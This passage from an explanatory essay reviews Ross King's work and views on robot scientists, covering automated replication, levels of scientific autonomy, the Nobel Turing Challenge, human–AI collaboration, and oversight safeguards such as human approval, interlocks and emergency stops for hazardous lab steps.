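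The size of each update depends on how often the robots miss real effects. In an invented example, a claim starts with a 60 per cent chance of being true. The robots confirm a true claim only half the time, because their cells or doses may differ from those in the original experiment, and confirm a false one 2.5 per cent of the time. A successful test raises the probability to about 97 per cent, but a failed one lowers it only to about 43 per cent. Treating every failure as a refutation would discard many true claims.

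Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, raise a related concern about the research used to decide which cancer treatments go on to human trials. They think this research currently advances many findings that are not reproducible, but they also want to know how often it fails to advance real effects.

King argues that people will never check more than a small fraction of published results. Replication studies are hard to fund and publish, and they can anger the original authors. The work is also difficult. Researchers in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat selected experiments from 29 influential papers but completed the work for only 18. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, they obtained partial results for seven of the other 11 papers and no experimental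 results for the remaining four.

Roper and colleagues put that project's cost at $52,574 per completed paper. They estimate that an automated laboratory could test the rest of their breast-cancer statements in five years for about $10 million, or $278 each. The two costs are not directly comparable, because the project repeated the main results of whole papers and corresponded with their authors, while Eve tested single statements. Finishing in five years would require testing about 7,000 statements a year, while the Eve study took 18 months to test 74.

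Automation would not solve the problem of funding, since someone has to pay for the robots. Eve tested only simple claims that a drug affects a gene, whereas many papers make more complicated claims that need other kinds of experiment. Roper and colleagues expect the hardest technical obstacle to be building software that understands enough cell biology to interpret a paper and design a suitable test.

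Translating published methods for robots has become easier. King's survey describes a 2026 chemistry system by Pagel and colleagues that extracts procedures from papers and converts them into code for a robot. The system identifies steps that the equipment cannot perform, revises the code and submits it for a physical test. But if a paper gives a duration only as "overnight", no software can recover the number of hours from the text.

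## What King leaves to human scientists

Software that could read any paper and design a suitable test would take over work that King's group once reserved for people. When the group announced its first robot scientist in January 2004, King said that the robot designed experiments "under our supervision", according to Innovations Report's *World’s first “robot scientist” proves a major success in the lab* (2004). Scientific American's *Robot Scientist As Effective As Humans At Lab Work* reported the team's assurance that robots would never fully replace graduate students or their professors, but would give them more time for creative leaps.

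After Adam's results appeared in 2009, King hoped for research teams of people and robots (Whittock, *Should we make way for the robots and leave the lab?*, 2009). In 2011 he wrote in Scientific American that people and robots could achieve more together than either could alone, with robots gradually taking a larger role. By April 2026, however, he was telling Robohub that machines would "sooner or later overtake humans in science". He still expects people to do science, but without having to pipette.

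### Skills, responsibilities and levels of autonomy

In his August 2026 survey, King says machines are currently better at searching large sets of hypotheses, considering many alternatives at once, finding patterns in complex data, running proofs and simulations, and monitoring experiments without tiring. He says people are currently better at choosing important questions, noticing that a problem has been framed wrongly, improvising, recognising which odd results matter, and inventing instruments. They also have practical laboratory knowledge that nobody has written down. King adds that people connect science to human values, settle disagreements through institutions, and accept responsibility for the consequences.

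King calls all these differences "present tendencies rather than permanent boundaries". That is plausible for the skills, but a machine that learned to improvise would still not be liable for an accident. King also argues elsewhere in the survey that choosing society's objectives is a political and ethical decision that machines should not make on their own. He therefore leaves people the tasks they do better than machines, a share he expects to shrink, and certain decisions for which someone has to be accountable, however capable the machines become.

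King describes the first kind of change with six levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Carries out only the calculations or searches that people request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
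| 2: Workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research and repeatedly select, approve or transfer information |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model within a set question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Poses subsidiary questions and investigates them across a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
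| 5: Open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, and runs long programmes | Take no part in the discovery process |

Even at Level 5, King wants the machine to work within objectives, laws, safety rules and budgets that people have set. The levels measure how much people intervene, not the quality of the science, so a Level 3 system might make a more important discovery than a Level 5 system.

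By these definitions, Adam reached Level 3 when it used its own results to choose further experiments. The 2026 yeast study is harder to classify because its software chose what to test, but people carried files between computers and checked every plan, which are features of Level 2. King would ask how much each human intervention mattered to the science, since supplying the decisive idea matters more than replacing a bottle of reagent.

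### The argument from chess

King's confidence that machines will reach the higher levels rests largely on an analogy with chess. In 2018, King and colleagues argued that scientific ability, like chess ability, forms a continuum, from the simple research of Adam and Eve, through the work of most human scientists, to that of Newton and Einstein. Within King's lifetime, computers went from playing chess poorly to beating the world champion. He told Robohub that if science has no sharp cutoff either, machines should keep improving as computers, algorithms and data improve.

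The analogy leaves open the possibility of a cutoff. Chess has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. King points out that experiments may take weeks or years and give ambiguous answers. A chess program also never has to invent a new piece, whereas great scientists sometimes change the terms in which a problem is stated. King thinks this ability may matter more than searching for answers within the existing terms. His example in the interview was Einstein's treatment of space and time as one four-dimensional continuum, and he said current AI was nowhere near clever enough for that.

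In June 2009 the physicist and Nobel laureate Philip Anderson responded to the Adam paper with a letter in *Science*, written with Elihu Abrahams and entitled "Machines fall short of revolutionary science". The title recalls the historian Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within an accepted framework, and scientific revolutions, in which they replace the framework. According to King, Anderson's view was that revolutionary science is so profound that it may be impossible to automate.

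Byrne, Liakata and colleagues (2009) replied for King's team that August in *Make way for robot scientists*. King and colleagues returned to the objection in 2018. They conceded that existing robots could not do revolutionary science, but added that very few human scientists could either. This is a good reply to anyone who says that a machine confined to normal science is not a scientist, but it does not address Anderson's doubt about what machines could ever do.

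The 2018 essay gives a similar answer to the objection that a robot does not know it is doing science. King and colleagues replied that they knew of no philosopher who denied that chess computers really play chess. By 2026 King had come to see this lack of awareness as a practical problem. He writes that current systems have no stable grasp of what they are doing and do not reliably distinguish what they know from what they have merely generated.

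On the other side, King cites Frank Wilczek, also a Nobel laureate in physics, who predicted in a 2006 book that the best physicist in 100 years would be a machine. King doesn't report Wilczek's reasons, so the citation shows only that eminent physicists disagree. Wilczek's prediction is also far more cautious than King's target of 2050.

### Mathematical proofs and everyday research

Mathematics provides the best recent evidence for King's side. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n* itself. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many values of *n*, arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. If δ were 0.01, multiplying the number of points by a million would multiply the number of pairs by about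 1.15 million. The extra factor may be small, but it grows without limit and faster than Erdős's conjecture allows.

The model used an unexpected link between geometry and algebraic number theory. King emphasises that the experts had missed this construction and that Timothy Gowers judged the result good enough for the strongest journals. Gowers was one of the outside mathematicians who checked and simplified the proof.

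The Erdős result undercuts the 2004 assurance, since finding a connection that specialists had missed is a fair example of a creative leap. But it doesn't refute Anderson, because a person had posed the question and the model answered it within existing mathematics.

Success in mathematics also does not automatically carry over to the laboratory. King explains that a proof can establish what follows from a model but not that the model describes the physical world. Mathematics is also closer to chess than biology is, because mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for cells to grow.

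Some programs carry out a whole computational study, such as the AI Scientist of 2024, which also writes papers. King judges their insights to be largely incremental and closely tied to the code they start from. Most such systems also depend on curated data, established tools and objectives that people set. King thinks real scientific insight requires new concepts and the ability to notice fundamental anomalies.

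This fits his remark to Robohub that AI lacks the big picture. But a 2024 program is old by the field's standards, and the weaknesses of early systems cannot establish a permanent limit. A machine that replaced a scientific framework would answer Anderson's doubt, but none has done so yet.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

King has linked his forecast to a public goal. In 2016 the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano called for an AI system that could make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The Nobel Turing Challenge began at a workshop in London in February 2020, and Kitano later set the target of building machines by 2050 that make such discoveries with a high degree of autonomy.

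In his survey, King asks for a new and important discovery in which the machine supplied the decisive idea, with a full record of what people contributed. No committee has to award the machine a prize, but other researchers must verify the result independently, and the system must succeed on more than one problem. King wants the question and the available information recorded before anyone knows the answer, because otherwise a model may be repeating something from its training data.

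King has changed his view of the odds of meeting the target more than once. He told Robohub that around the time of the pandemic he thought the chance was falling. He said large language models had since made success "much more likely", although he doubted that they would be enough by themselves. In the same interview he said that AI was not close to choosing its own research questions and directing a field. Four months later, he wrote in the survey's abstract that progress was "ahead of schedule".

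Both statements can be true, since a project with 24 years left can be ahead of schedule and still far from finished. According to the survey, no existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. But the survey lists its milestones without dates, so readers cannot check whether the project is ahead of schedule, and the phrase is best read as King's impression of the pace. The Erdős result, which came between the interview and the survey, may have contributed to that impression, though he does not say so.

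King is also unsure what kind of machine would succeed. It might need broad intelligence, or it might excel at physics with no grasp of poetry, just as a chess computer can only play chess. He is wary of intuition on this question because he had not expected language models to work so well. He had assumed they would need a deep internal model of the world, or even a body.

### Whether the partnership lasts

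In 2018 King and colleagues hoped that people and robots would do better science together than either could alone, and they pointed out that teams of people and programs still played the best chess. But in the 2026 survey King says that human help that was useful when chess programs were weak may become useless or harmful as they improve, and he expects the same in science.

He supports this with a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but significantly worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

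Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 per cent of cases correctly, a program 80 per cent and the two together 76 per cent. The program has helped the doctor, but the hospital would get more correct diagnoses from the program alone. King calls the doctor's improvement augmentation and reserves "synergy" for a team that does better than either member alone. When he told Robohub that "a human plus AI is better than a human alone", he was claiming only augmentation.

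Losses in human-AI teams were particularly common when the task was to make a decision, while gains were more likely in open-ended creative tasks. Teams also did better when the person was better than the AI at the task to begin with. Research involves both decisions and creative work, so people might still improve a machine's hypotheses after they can no longer improve its choice between two explanations. But the experiments were not long research projects, and they used AI systems much weaker than those of 2026.

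This evidence suggests that much of the partnership will end if machines overtake people. King nevertheless writes that human–AI collaboration is "not a temporary compromise on the path to complete automation". If he means that human skill will still be needed, the claim is hard to reconcile with his account of chess. It makes more sense if he means that people will still set goals and take responsibility, since those roles do not depend on who is the better scientist.

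Automation could also weaken the skills that people would need for those roles. Junior scientists learn judgement by preparing samples, cleaning data and drafting papers, which are among the first tasks machines will take over. A scientist who has never run an experiment by hand may not see why an automated one has failed. The 2004 promise of more time for creative leaps rested on the assumption that people would still learn enough to make them. King wants universities to redesign scientific training to address this problem, but he does not want laboratories to preserve inefficient work for its own sake.

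### Discoveries that people can understand

King thinks people should not have to take a machine's results on trust. He adopts a test from the AI researcher Donald Michie, who distinguished three grades of machine learning in 1988. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

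In 2018 Stephen Muggleton and colleagues carried out what King calls the first experimental demonstration of the third grade. Their participants could not reliably work out a rule about relationships from examples, but they could apply it to new cases when given a definition that a program had learned. King wants similar tests for scientific discoveries, to see whether scientists taught by a machine can make predictions or design experiments that they couldn't before. A fluent explanation would not be enough, because a language model may produce one that has little to do with how it reached the result.

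Understanding is especially hard to define in mathematics. A computer can check every step of a proof without helping anyone see why the theorem is true. King notes that there is no consensus on what mathematical understanding is, or on how informal insight relates to formal proof. With his test, researchers could measure at least part of this understanding, for example by checking whether mathematicians who had studied an AI proof were better at solving related problems. The test would not measure all of it, since someone can apply a rule correctly without knowing why it holds.

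The test may also be hard to meet in cell biology, where the whole system is too large for one person to understand. King therefore proposes explanations at several levels of detail. People might then understand any part they examined without understanding the whole.

King thinks credit should go to the source of the ideas. If a machine supplied the essential hypothesis, the scientific record should name the system and describe its contribution, while human authors vouch for the paper. Journals generally refuse to list AI as an author because software cannot be held accountable, and British and American patent law still requires a human inventor.

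### Danger and control

In October 2023 King and other researchers met at a castle near Stockholm to discuss the Nobel Turing Challenge, and decided to draw up a statement on ethics. In *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, King, Kitano and colleagues say that fully automating Nobel-quality discoveries is achievable by 2050, and pledge transparency, fairness, respect for privacy and safeguards against misuse. In *Stockholm declaration on AI ethics*, a letter to *Nature* in February 2024, King, Scassa and colleagues urged other scientists to sign the declaration. The declaration calls for "rigorous oversight" but does not say who should provide it or what a signatory must do.

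One of King's concerns in his 2026 survey is that control of the best machines could create a "new scientific aristocracy" of states, companies and universities. Rich organisations might also use automated invention to patent vast numbers of molecules and materials, which would obstruct everyone else's research. He wants governments to fund computing and automated laboratories as shared facilities, as they do telescopes.

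He also worries about dual use, because knowledge that helps make medicines can also help make weapons. An AI Scientist adds to this danger because it can combine technical knowledge with planning, purchasing and physical work. King cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concluded that general-purpose AI can give detailed help relevant to biological and chemical weapons. The report also stressed that the increase in real-world risk is uncertain, because there are other practical barriers to making an effective weapon.

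King recommends several independent safeguards, so that one failure does not expose the system's full capability. They include checks on users, limits on what the system can buy without permission, and screening by the companies that supply materials. Hazardous or irreversible steps should need explicit human approval. The laboratory should have interlocks (devices that physically prevent a dangerous action) and emergency stops that work independently of the AI. Even the most capable planner should be unable to override them, partly because a series of steps can be dangerous even when each step is permitted.

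Legal responsibility stays with people and institutions, because a program cannot lose its licence, go to prison or compensate a victim. King argues that whoever presses the last button should not take all the blame, because the developer may know of a fault that the user cannot see, and the laboratory may have neglected its safety equipment. He wants each institution to decide, before a system starts work, who may authorise experiments, who can stop them and who will answer for the results.

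### When the machine is more reliable

King also says that the judgment of the person, machine or team with the best record on a task should carry the most weight. A scientist should not reject a well-tested machine's conclusion merely because it feels wrong. This principle seems to conflict with giving people the final say over hazardous experiments, since the machine may become the better judge of what is hazardous.

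Refusing permission for an experiment is different from disputing a conclusion, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Suppose a machine clears 10,000 experiments as safe and is wrong about ten. A human reviewer catches five of the ten but also blocks five per cent of the safe experiments, or about 500. The reviewer makes far more mistakes than the machine, yet halves the number of accidents. That is worth losing 500 experiments if the accidents would be bad enough, which is a good reason to require approval only for the most dangerous steps.

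The arrangement works only if the reviewer notices things that the machine misses. King warns that people become less vigilant after seeing many correct answers, and that a reviewer who approves work in name only can create an illusion of accountability. He asks that reviewers have enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene. Competence will be the hardest of these to maintain if machines do most of the work that people now learn from.

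King proposes "virtual research councils", software that would divide computing power, laboratory time and samples among competing projects, within objectives that people had authorised. If the objective were to reduce deaths from malaria, the software might then choose between a vaccine for young children and a drug for pregnant women. That choice depends partly on evidence, which the software may assess better than any committee, but it also determines who benefits first. By King's own principles, people should decide who benefits first, so they would have to authorise much more than the general goal.
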